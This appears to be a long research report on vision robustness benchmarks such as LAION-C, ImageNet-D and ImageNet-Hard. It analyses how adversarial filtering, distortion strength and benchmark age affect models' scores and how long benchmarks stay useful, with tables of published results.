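Models may have passed the human average on LAION-C by learning which backgrounds go with which objects, rather than by recognising the objects themselves. When stickers cover most of a photograph, the visible background can still suggest a bird or a boat, and Li and colleagues think the models used such clues. The researchers also compared which images people and models got wrong. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical mistakes, most models scored below 0.45.

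Models can exceed human accuracy on these images. People had a few seconds per image, and the fine-tuned ViT-H's results show that the images contain much more usable information than people could extract in that time.

### An average of finished and unfinished tests

When LAION-C was released, CLIP ViT-L scored 98.6% on its luminance checkerboard images and EVA-G scored 97.2%. CLIP even outscored the network trained on the distortion. These images could still distinguish weaker models, since ResNet-50 scored 23.4%, but the best models had almost no room to improve.

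Stickers were the hardest distortion for the best models, with a top score of 53.4%, but even the fine-tuned network reached only 67.4% on them. If the fine-tuned network's score on each distortion is roughly the ceiling, the best models have 35 points left to gain on vertical lines, 27 on mosaics, 14 on stickers and 9 on geometric shapes. Geometric shapes would then probably be the next distortion to stop separating strong models, and vertical lines the last.

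The figures for shapes and stickers need some caution because the paper's results for ViT-H are inconsistent. In the main results, the model scored 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers before fine-tuning, but the breakdown by strength gives averages of about 12% and 45%. Two versions of BEiT v2 have a similar odd pattern in the main results, so some of the tests may have used different versions of these distortions.

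For the other four distortions, the breakdown agrees with the averages. It shows that the strengths also run out at different times. These are ViT-H's scores (%) before fine-tuning:

| Distortion | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 | Strength 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 89.0 | 71.9 | 35.8 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Vertical lines | 79.9 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 19.4 |
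| Glitched | 95.9 | 86.2 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 47.1 |
| Luminance | 99.7 | 98.4 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 56.6 |

The weakest luminance setting was already saturated at 99.7%, while the two strongest mosaics were not far above chance. A later model whose average rose by 10 points might have improved at every strength or only at intermediate ones.

The average can also make LAION-C look stagnant at the top when individual distortions still clearly separate the models. EVA-G and EVA02-L are 0.7 points apart overall, well under the 3-point difference that the benchmark was sized to detect, but EVA-G is 13 points ahead on stickers and EVA02-L is 7 points ahead on glitched images.

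As of late 2026, no newer model seems to have a published score on LAION-C. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the benchmark's code to distort other image collections, in order to study models that adapt during testing and may encounter unfamiliar classes. Those results can't be compared with the release scores, so the share of headroom closed since June 2025 is unknown.

### Newer multimodal models under distortion

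The best recent evidence on distorted images comes from a different benchmark, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026). It applies 49 kinds of distortion to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. It uses 42 of them at three strengths and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, in a single version, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

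MMBench, the first question set, mostly tests visual perception. The table shows accuracy on its undistorted images (%) and the losses in percentage points. The average loss is calculated from the relative losses that Saxena and colleagues report.

| Model | Undistorted | Average loss over 133 settings | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
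| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 2.7 | 29.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 32.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 |

On average, then, distortion barely lowers these models' scores. Many of the settings are kinds of noise, blur and compression that are common on the web, and most of the mild ones lower a model's score by no more than a point. But a few settings lower it by about 30 points. The worst were strong versions of "upsample", which resamples the image, and of elastic warping, which bends it. An average over all 133 settings would hide these large drops and make the benchmark look nearly saturated.

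A distortion's strength was a poor guide to its difficulty. A strong change in brightness lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Mild glass blur even lowered scores more than strong glass blur did. Saxena and colleagues suspect that warping and resampling disturb the small square patches into which these models divide an image, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, strength levels chosen by eye, or tuned on an older model as in LAION-C, may not run from easy to hard for a newer model.

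Some of the lost points probably don't reflect model errors. Turning the image upside down cost 10.3 points, inverting the colours cost 10.1, and mirroring the image cost 6.9. The questions and answers stayed the same, even though mirroring changes the correct answers to questions about left and right, and inverting the colours changes those to questions about colour. A model that described the altered image correctly would lose points on such questions.

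The second question set, MMMU-Pro, requires specialist knowledge and reasoning. Losses there were smaller, at most 14.5 points, but this isn't evidence that the models saw better, because the images contributed so little to the answers. Removing the images entirely lowered scores by only 12 points on average, compared with 47 on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher with distorted images, but on 532 questions that difference is well within chance.

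The first version of *VLM-RobustBench* tested only open-weight models. The later conference version covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, however, so the strongest systems of 2026 may cope better with warping and resampling.

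## What does selecting images that fool one model do to later scores?

Adversarial filtering keeps only the images that one or more surrogate models get wrong. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-D and ImageNet-Hard all use it. It enlarges both the release gap and the later gain, so a model that recognises only a few more in every hundred unfiltered images can score tens of points higher on the benchmark.

### How four points become 42

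Suppose a surrogate model misclassifies 600 images in a pool of 10,000, and those 600 become the benchmark. A second model, the target, also misclassifies 600 images in the pool, including 400 of the benchmark images. It classifies the other 200 benchmark images correctly, so it scores 33%. A newer model misclassifies only 200 images in the pool, including 150 from the benchmark, so it scores 75%.

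| Model | Errors in the pool | Errors shared with the surrogate | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate | 600 | 600 | 94% | 0% |
| Target | 600 | 400 | 94% | 33% |
| Newer model | 200 | 150 | 98% | 75% |
| Unrelated model | 600 | 150 | 94% | 75% |

The general rule is

benchmark accuracy = 1 − (share of the pool that both models get wrong) / (share that the surrogate gets wrong)

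Dividing by the surrogate's 6% error rate multiplies any change in the shared errors by about 17. If the surrogate erred on only 2% of the pool, the factor would be 50, so more accurate surrogates produce larger changes in the score. The target's 200 other errors don't count, because the surrogate got those images right.

The unrelated model in the last row is no more accurate on the pool than the target, but it matches the newer model on the benchmark because it makes different mistakes from the surrogate. A high score on a filtered set can therefore mean that a model recognizes images better, or only that it makes different mistakes from the surrogate.

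For filtering to lower the target's score, the target and surrogate must also make similar mistakes. If their errors were independent, both models would misclassify only about 36 of the same images, and the target would score 94% on the benchmark, the same as on the pool.

Measuring the share of headroom closed largely avoids the magnification. The newer model closes 62.5% of the target's headroom on the benchmark and 67% on the pool. But this measure is still misleading for the unrelated model, which would also appear to close 62.5% of the headroom on the benchmark without any improvement on the pool.

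This selection also increases the share of wrong labels. If 100 of the 10,000 images had wrong labels and the surrogate recognised what they really showed, all 100 would enter the benchmark and make up 17% of it. Unless someone removes them afterwards, as ImageNet-D and ImageNet-Hard tried to do, they lower the highest achievable score by about 17 percentage points.

### Were ImageNet-D's images hard before filtering?

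Before filtering, pictures of unusual scenes, such as a bench in a swimming pool, were on average easier for CLIP than ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues report that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 95.79% on the unfiltered pictures with unusual backgrounds, 94.02% on those with unusual textures and 93.75% on those with unusual materials. It scored only 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. CLIP's low scores at the benchmark's release therefore came from the selection of images, not from the unusual scenes themselves.

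These figures also imply that the benchmark represents at most 4.2% of the background pool, because only images that fooled CLIP ViT-L/14 could get in. Fixing errors on 1% of that pool would add at least 24 points to the score if all those images were in the benchmark. SigLIP later scored about 43 points higher on backgrounds than the best CLIP model at release, but the extra correct answers make up less than 2% of the background pool.

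Zhang and colleagues also tested how the number of surrogates affects difficulty. They filtered the background pictures with one to eight surrogates, drawn from five versions of CLIP and three ordinary classifiers, then measured the accuracy of three other models: CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. All three did worse as the number of surrogates rose, but the decline slowed after four, the number the researchers chose for the benchmark.

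Extra surrogates make a set harder, as the worked example shows. Suppose a second surrogate fails on 300 of the 400 benchmark images that the target gets wrong, but on only 50 of the 200 that it gets right. The benchmark shrinks to 350 images, and the target's score falls from 33% to 14%. Each new surrogate removes images that fooled the others because of quirks specific to those models.

The slower decline after four surrogates could mean that the remaining images are hard for almost any model, or that a fifth or sixth surrogate adds little because it resembles the first four. Part of the overall decline may also come from images in which the generator failed to draw the object. Such images will fool every surrogate, and the human check came only after the filtering.

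The most revealing test applied the same filter to ImageNet's own photographs. The table shows accuracy (%):

| Model | All of ImageNet | ImageNet photographs that fooled the surrogates | ImageNet-D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated images can expose shared failures about as well as natural ones, at a lower cost. The results also show that a large gap can appear without any distribution shift. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 57 points lower on the filtered photographs than on ImageNet as a whole, even though those photographs come from ImageNet. Its score on ImageNet-D was 46 points lower than on ImageNet. A gap at release on a filtered set is therefore poor evidence that unusual backgrounds or textures confuse a model.

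Wrong labels may partly explain why the natural photographs were harder. ImageNet's validation set contains many wrong labels, and the filter would raise their share. This could lower the multimodal models' scores further, because the wrong option they were given came from CLIP's mistakes. If the label was wrong and CLIP had named the object correctly, choosing the correct name would count as an error.

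The unfamiliar look of generated images still affected older classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on ImageNet plus about 111,000 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D, but by only 0.9 points on ImageNet and 4.6 on ObjectNet. Using the same number of extra ImageNet photographs instead raised ImageNet-D accuracy by only 1.8 points. Training on easy generated images can therefore raise a model's score on the filtered set much more than its scores on other benchmarks.

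### Altered photographs in MMDT

A second benchmark, *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), allows a rough comparison of losses before and after filtering. This suite of safety and reliability tests for multimodal models includes COCO photographs altered in six ways. Three were corruptions of the ImageNet-C type (zoom blur, noise and pixelation). For the other three, an image-editing model repainted the photograph in the style of Van Gogh, an oil painting or a watercolour. Models answered questions about the identity, number, location or attributes of objects in the images.

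The team used three open surrogates: LLaVA with the Mistral language model, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. It looked for questions that a surrogate answered correctly on the original photograph but wrongly on the altered one, and selected 960 of them. The published results give the surrogates' losses before this selection and the losses of seven mostly different models after it, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table averages both, in percentage points:

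| Alteration | Three surrogates, before filtering | Seven models, after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoom blur | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| Van Gogh style | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Pixelation | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| Oil-painting style | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Watercolour style | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Average | 3.4 | 11.2 |

The losses after filtering are about three times as large, but the six alterations stay in the same order. The filter seems to have enlarged real differences in difficulty without creating new ones. The factor of three is approximate because the two columns cover different models. GPT-4V also sometimes refused to answer questions about badly distorted images, which added to its losses.

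Most of the surrogates' failures, however, did not transfer to other models. On the selected questions, a surrogate had gone from a right answer to a wrong one, while the seven other models' average losses ranged from 4 points (CogVLM) to 17 points (InternVL2). GPT-4o lost nothing on the noisy images. Noise had rarely affected the surrogates either, so the few failures available for selection may have been largely accidental.

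### The case for filtering

Because a benchmark can't be tested on future models, Zhang and colleagues use the shared failures of existing models as a substitute, reasoning that images which fool several models will probably fool new ones too. Their best evidence is MiniGPT-4, which scored 24 points lower on the filtered ImageNet photographs than on ImageNet as a whole. Its image encoder is also of the CLIP type but comes from a different family, EVA, whereas LLaVA's is an OpenAI model like the CLIP surrogates. Across all 25 models in the study, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to do better on ImageNet-D, so the filtering broadly preserved their ranking.

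Filtering also greatly reduces the testing needed to compare models. When models get 95% of a pool right, most images don't help distinguish between them. In the worked example, 600 images drawn at random from the pool would put the newer model about 3.5 standard errors ahead of the target, while the 600 filtered images put it about 16 ahead. Matching that precision with random images would take about 20 times as many, and each one would need a human check and a query to every model. The extra precision is useful only if the models' mistakes on the filtered images are representative of their mistakes in general.

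Evidence from text benchmarks supports the claim that examples selected to fool one model are also harder for others. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models separately. Their procedure, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the text and repeatedly removes the examples that most of them get right. Filtering with a stronger model generally produced a harder set for all the models. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%.

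A much better model can still do well on items selected to be hard for another model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukrainian judicial examinations. To remove those that a model could answer from the options alone, the study hid the question and discarded items that Claude Haiku 4.5 still got right in at least five of eight attempts. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5%.

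After correcting for each model's habit of favouring certain answer positions, Ovcharov found that 14 of 18 models scored within about 3 points of chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above it and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 points above. Haiku's failures were a good guide to how similar or weaker models would do, but not to how the strongest would. A stronger model could likewise score much higher than earlier ones on a filtered image benchmark where progress seems to have stalled.

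### Which models does filtering penalise?

Selecting images that fool one model, the surrogate, lowers that model's later scores the most. On ImageNet-Hard, which Taesiri and colleagues filtered with a single CLIP model, that model scores below the far weaker AlexNet. This ranking is obviously misleading, but the same bias can affect related models in ways that are harder to notice.

Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on which model was used to filter the dataset. When they filtered with a given model, a separately trained version of the same base model nearly always fell several places and never rose. Rankings changed most on MNLI and SNLI, a similar dataset. On two multiple-choice datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

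Random variation could explain some of the changes. When filtering pushes every model close to chance, a handful of answers can move a model several places in the rankings. The filter also favoured examples whose labels human annotators disagreed on, especially with stronger surrogates, so the rankings depended heavily on the most disputed labels. Using several surrogates might reduce the bias against any one of them, but Phang and colleagues point out that it would not solve the problem of disputed labels.

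*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) measures the penalty a model incurs by helping to select a benchmark's questions. A panel of models votes on each question by answering it, and the question stays in the benchmark only if few enough members answer correctly. One member's vote matters only when the number of other members who answered correctly is exactly at the threshold. The question then stays if that member gets it wrong and is removed if the member gets it right. A model's own vote therefore can't raise its score on the final benchmark, whatever the questions or threshold, as long as the same answers are used for selection and scoring.

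Selection lowers a panel member's score less when the panel is larger. In simulations with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that a member lost 4.1 points on average with eight models on the panel and 0.4 with 96. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, members lost 6.5 points with eight models and 1.0 with 64. Related models that had not voted lost much less. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, that family's other models were at a disadvantage of only 0.66 points on BigCodeBench.

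Li found little sign of general unfairness in released benchmarks. MMLU-Pro removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and four of those models were from the Llama-2 family. Among 154 models and their descendants, Li established 36 cases in which two models changed order between the full set of questions and those that MMLU-Pro kept. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. Among the 35 original systems that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, changes of order were no more common than in random subsets. MMLU-Pro also removed questions in a later review, so the eight-model filter may not have caused all of the reversals.

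ImageNet-D's filter was stricter than these panels because it excluded an image if any of its four surrogates, three of them CLIP models, answered correctly. The small penalty Li found for related models may therefore understate ImageNet-D's effect on other CLIP models. Refiltering the same pool with SigLIP models instead of CLIP would show how much of SigLIP's lead comes from the choice of surrogates, but no one seems to have published such a test.

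Another part of MMDT shows that failures created on purpose can be mostly specific to one model. Xu and colleagues added small disturbances to photographs, tuned each one to fool one of three surrogate models, and kept the images that succeeded. On object recognition, a LLaVA model scored 26% on images tuned against the Mistral version of LLaVA, but about 96% on images tuned against the other two surrogates. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and five other models scored between 84% and 98% on the images tuned against LLaVA. This is an extreme case, because tuned disturbances exploit the details of one network much more closely than a filter does. Still, a benchmark made only of such images would have ranked LLaVA far below models that it nearly matched or beat on the undisturbed photographs.

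## How long does a vision robustness benchmark stay useful?

How long a benchmark stays useful depends on whether researchers use it to rank the best models, to diagnose a particular weakness, or to check that a new model isn't worse than an old one. It usually stops being useful for ranking first. By April 2025, ImageNet-R could no longer separate SigLIP 2 from Perception Encoder, but a sharp drop in a new model's score would still show that something had gone wrong.

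### Ranking, diagnosis and checking for losses

A benchmark can rank two models only if their scores differ by more than the noise. At the best scores published so far, two models must differ by about 1.9 points on ImageNet-D, or 1.3 on ImageNet-Hard, to be distinguishable with 95% confidence. The same formula gives about 0.4 points for LAION-C's 131,040 images, but this is probably too low. Those images are 30 versions each of 4,368 photographs, and a model that fails on one version will often fail on others. Li and colleagues sized the set to detect a difference of 3 points.

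Small differences in score can also mislead for reasons the standard error doesn't capture. Datology AI, a company that curates training data, argues that gains of a few percent on multimodal benchmarks more plausibly come from overfitting to a benchmark's quirks than from better ability. If that applies to image recognition too, a benchmark's rankings become unreliable well before its top scores are statistically tied.

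Replacing a saturated benchmark changes the ranking of models somewhat. Li and colleagues ranked 40 models on ImageNet-C and LAION-C and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between the two rankings, so about one pair of models in six switches order. They also report that nine models' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with 10 on other shifted datasets. Much of that spread probably comes from mixing mild and strong distortions, since the LAION-trained models in their main results average between 36% and 57%.

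A benchmark can remain useful for diagnosis after the leading models have tied, because diagnosis compares each model with itself under different conditions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, because unstable wrong answers turned into right ones, while the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options became less reliable. This analysis requires access to those probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

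Some diagnostic uses of a benchmark need no accuracy score and have no leaderboard to saturate. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve the ImageNet photographs most similar to images from ImageNet-D. It often returned pictures with a similar background, or pictures of an object associated with that background, which shows what caused its mistakes. *PUG* describes a test on rendered animals that measures whether changing one factor shifts CLIP-type models' image representations in the same direction for every animal. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the average was 0.78 for background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size.

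A saturated benchmark is better than a hard one for checking that a model hasn't got worse, because percentages near 100 vary less by chance. With 30,000 images, as in ImageNet-R, a fall of 0.3 points from 96.5% is detectable, while a fall from 50% would have to be about 0.8 points to be detected. Such a check revealed a small loss when Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, which means four times as many errors.

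Old test sets can also reveal weaknesses in a new model design. *Analyzing Diffusion and Autoregressive Vision Language Models in Multimodal Embedding Space* (2026) compares ordinary multimodal models with ones that generate text by filling in masked words. The table shows the accuracy (%) of both kinds when they turn images and text into lists of numbers for matching, much as CLIP does.

| Model | Text generation | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
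| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | word by word | 72.7 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | word by word | 68.9 | 39.2 | 77.4 |
| LaViDa | filling in masked words | 64.3 | 42.0 | 79.3 |
| MMaDA | filling in masked words | 27.0 | 2.4 | 34.5 |

A benchmark that is saturated for one group of models can still be useful for another. Image-text models score above 90% on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, but MMaDA does poorly on both. The new way of generating text that MMaDA shares with LaViDa is not enough to explain this result, because LaViDa keeps up with the ordinary models on the shifted sets despite a lower ImageNet score.

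### What do the scores since release show?

The next table lists published top-1 accuracy (%) on the newer sets. "Unpublished" means no comparable score for a newer model seems to exist.

| Benchmark and models | Released | Best score at release | Best later comparable score | Months between | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-D, image-text models | March 2024 | 21.96 (CLIP) | about 64 (SigLIP) | at most 9 | 91 to 100 |
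| ImageNet-D, multimodal models with two options | March 2024 | 71.96 (MiniGPT-4) in the main comparison, 72.90 (LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna) in the supplement | unpublished | | 91 to 100 |
| ImageNet-Hard, all models | April 2023 | 39.0 (EfficientNet-L2) | 42.2 (model not named) | 43 | 56 to 85 |
| PUG: ImageNet, all models | August 2023 | about 42 (Swin) | unpublished | | unpublished |
| PUG: SPAR, left and right with two animals | August 2023 | 56.2 | unpublished | | unpublished |
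| LAION-C, all models | June 2025 | 67.5 (EVA-G) | unpublished | | about 88 |

Only two rows have a later score, and neither shows how long a benchmark stays useful. SigLIP was older than ImageNet-D, so the months between its score and CLIP's measure how long it took someone to run the test. The only dated ImageNet-D score from a model newer than the benchmark is AIMv2's, which Sahota published 11 months after release. It is lower than SigLIP's. The two ImageNet-Hard scores come from different groups of models.

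The history of ImageNet-A shows that a straight line through ImageNet-Hard's two scores is useless for forecasting when the benchmark will saturate. That line would reach a ceiling of 64% around 2051.

### How quickly did ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R fall?

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, 18 months after ImageNet-A first appeared (July 2019) and seven months after ImageNet-R did (June 2020). Taesiri and colleagues found that the best of four networks older than ImageNet-A scored 2.69% on that benchmark, while CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 71.28%. On ImageNet-R, they found that the best score rose from 35.39% to 87.74%.

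CLIP closed about 70% of the gap to 100% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 81% on ImageNet-R in a single step. Progress was much slower after that. In April 2025, more than four years later, Bolya and colleagues reported Perception Encoder scores that raised those shares to only 92% and 95%. A straight line through the 2019 and 2021 ImageNet-A scores would have reached 100% before the end of 2021.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both lost most of their difficulty when a new kind of model arrived, and the timing had little to do with either benchmark. ImageNet-A kept ranking strong models for years afterward. It still separated SigLIP 2 from Perception Encoder 69 months after its release, while ImageNet-R, then 58 months old, did not. By December 2026 the four newer benchmarks were 18 to 44 months old, so each had been out at least as long as ImageNet-A had when CLIP appeared. A similar jump in scores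 could already have happened on PUG or LAION-C without anyone measuring it.

*Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) traced thousands of benchmarks across computer vision and language processing. Many approached saturation quickly, many others never came into wide use, and progress often came in unforeseen bursts. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, the study did not include a quantitative test for when a benchmark is saturated.

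### What happened to 60 text benchmarks?

Akhtar and colleagues supplied such a test with their saturation index and applied it to 60 text benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. They counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was at least 0.7. By that standard 29 were saturated, and 14 of these had an index of 0.9 or more. The team then compared groups of benchmarks to see which properties went with saturation:

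| Property | Groups compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | under 24 months, over 60 months | 42.9% and 54.5% saturated; trend not significant |
| Test data | 56 public, 4 private | no meaningful difference |
| Answer format | 28 with fixed options, 31 open-ended | no meaningful difference |
| Question templates | 14 with, 46 without | no significant difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
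| Who wrote or selected the items | experts, crowd workers | expert sets less saturated, also at similar ages |
| Documented quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | those with problems more saturated, but 21 months older on average |

Age makes several of these comparisons hard to interpret. Multilingual benchmarks look more durable than English ones, but they are also newer, so model developers have had less time to work on them. Age also complicates the comparison for quality problems, where causation could run in the other direction too, because people have had longer to find faults in older benchmarks. Crowdsourced benchmarks are also older than expert-curated ones. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in the expert-curated sets even at comparable ages, and they name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as old benchmarks that still separate the best models, but they warn that age may explain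 part of the difference.

The paper's evidence about age is weaker than its summary suggests. Saturation rates increase with age according to the abstract, and age strongly predicts saturation according to the introduction. The simple trend is not significant, and with only 60 benchmarks, the difference between 42.9% and 54.5% amounts to just a few of them. In a regression that includes all the properties together, age and test set size are the most consistent factors. However, the regression explains 88% of the variation in the index, which is a suspiciously close fit for so many properties and so few benchmarks.

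The link with test set size is partly built into the index, because a larger set lowers the standard error. Going from 500 questions to 50,000 cuts the standard error to about a third, even after the team's adjustment for size. Larger sets do separate models better, but the regression isn't independent evidence of that.

The finding on hidden test data is based on four private benchmarks. Even if hiding the data halved the rate of saturation, we would expect it to keep only about one of the four from saturating. The result gives reason to doubt that secrecy protects a benchmark strongly, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

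Akhtar and colleagues' 48% describes benchmarks in active use, not the chance that a new one will saturate. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by model developers, kept those that at least five reports had used, and required a reasonably current leaderboard. They also added some from highly cited papers and targeted searches. A benchmark that developers dropped after it saturated, or never took up, was unlikely to enter the sample.

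### What carries over to images?

The result on hidden data fits what happened to ImageNet-R. CLIP improved on it largely because web data contains so many drawings and paintings, and hiding the test images would not have changed that. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that secrecy doesn't help text benchmarks much once developers know what kind of question to expect.

Developers can adapt their models to the type of image a benchmark uses, as happened with ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues cite *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021), which found that some training methods worked well on ImageNet-C only because they altered the training images in ways similar to the benchmark's corruptions. LAION-C is vulnerable to the same problem because its code is public and fine-tuning on its distortions raises scores sharply.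 Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on the distortions except for analysis, so how long the benchmark stays useful depends partly on whether researchers comply.

The benefit of expert curation is harder to transfer, since anyone can recognise a bench or a backpack. Expertise would matter more for ImageNet's narrow classes, such as dog breeds, and for finding wrong labels, such as the many that remained in ImageNet-Hard.

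Akhtar and colleagues suspect that age matters because developers repeatedly tune their models against the same test, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Such tuning would only affect benchmarks that developers use. Slow progress on ImageNet-Hard over 43 months is poor evidence that the benchmark is durable, because hardly anyone was trying to raise scores on it.

### Benchmarks that fall out of use

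A benchmark can stop being useful long before its scores approach the ceiling if researchers stop reporting new results on it. This seems to be more common than saturation among the newer vision benchmarks, judging by the gaps in the table of their scores. It also happens to text benchmarks, even famous ones. Akhtar and colleagues excluded BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, because its leaderboard data wasn't current enough.

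Rarely used benchmarks tend to stay that way, because a team with a new model wants to compare it with earlier ones and so picks the tests that earlier papers reported. This favours ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, even where models' scores on them are nearly tied. When Ramachandran and colleagues tested seven multimodal models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they too used ImageNet and its established variants. A newer benchmark has no earlier scores to compare against, and each paper that leaves it out makes later teams less likely to use it.

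Unclear test conditions add to the problem. A developer running a multimodal model on ImageNet-D must decide how many answer options to offer and which model should supply the wrong ones. Kisel and colleagues found that such choices matter a great deal, so results from two teams that choose differently aren't comparable.

Disuse, unlike saturation, takes little effort to reverse. ImageNet-D has fewer than 5,000 images, and the weights of the open models tested at its release are still available for a rerun under the same conditions. Scores from closed models can become impossible to reproduce, because a company can withdraw the model. This risk applies to both of LAION-C's multimodal baselines, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

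### When should a benchmark be retired or revised?

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the design stage when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. They suggest acting once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. They also recommend publishing confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores, so that users can tell when a benchmark is nearing that point. They set no numerical threshold for retirement, and none of the four newer vision benchmarks seems to have been released with a retirement rule.

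When models tie on a benchmark, the right response depends on why they are tied. If they all score near the ceiling and the labels are sound, evaluators can remove the benchmark from rankings and use it only to check whether new models have lost accuracy. The weaker settings of LAION-C's luminance checkerboard distortion already meet these conditions. LAION-C's strongest sticker setting is too hard, since even the network trained on the distortions classified only 14.3% of its images correctly. Excluding both from the overall average would make the score better reflect the differences between strong models.

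If the models are tied well below 100%, flaws in the test may be the cause. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, which found that many frequently failed tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. ImageNet-Hard needs a similar review, and correcting its labels would improve it more than adding harder images.

A benchmark may also be too coarse to show real differences between models. Akhtar and colleagues propose remedies that include more items, harder items and separate scores for subgroups. Testing on all 313 ObjectNet classes instead of the usual 113 adds items without requiring new photographs. Bolya and colleagues criticise the 113-class version for rewarding performance on ImageNet's classes over generality. On that version, Perception Encoder leads SigLIP 2 by 0.2 points, or about 0.6 standard errors if the classes are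 of similar size. With all 313 classes the lead is 0.9 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, so the full set can still rank two models that are too close to rank on the usual version.

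## Do benchmarks that can be regenerated saturate more slowly?

Nobody seems to have measured whether benchmarks that can produce new images saturate more slowly than fixed ones. The closest evidence, from question-answering benchmarks for multimodal models, suggests that new images of the same kind help little once the task has become easy. A harder setting or a new factor can make models fail again, but the new scores are then hard to compare with the old ones.

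### Four ways to renew a benchmark

Scores can approach the ceiling because models have memorised the test images or because they have become good at the task. Replacing the images removes the benefit of memorising them, but a model that has learned to recognise backpacks in wheat fields will also recognise them in new pictures of wheat fields.

Benchmark makers can rerun a pipeline in four ways:

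| Operation | Example | Against memorised items | Against a task that has become easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw fresh images with the same settings | New PUG scenes with the same kinds of objects and backgrounds | Works | Does not work |
| Raise a difficulty setting | More stickers over a LAION-C photograph | Works if the photographs are new too | Works until nobody can recognise the object |
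| Filter again with newer models | Keeping only the generated pictures that SigLIP gets wrong | Works if the pictures are new | Works best against models that resemble the new surrogates |
| Add a factor | Printing a misleading word on the picture | Works if the pictures are new | Works until models learn to handle the new factor |

Altering old images protects less against memorisation than replacing them. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) warns that a model that has memorised a question may still recognise a slightly changed version. The paper proposes changing the task instead, for example by asking the model to describe the image or write a question about it. A model that had only memorised answers would do well on the original question but badly on the other tasks.

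Fresh images can also help rank nearly tied models, because they enlarge the test set. Separating two models that score 96.5% and 96.6% would take about 260,000 images. That is feasible with a game engine, since *PUG* rendered one set of 215,040 images in about an hour on 64 graphics processors. However, a lead of a tenth of a point might only reflect how well each model handles that engine's graphics.

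### The case for generating images on demand

Bordes and colleagues argue in *PUG* that rendered images have reliable labels because a script sets everything in the scene. They point out that an image generator may ignore part of its prompt or reproduce pictures from its training data.

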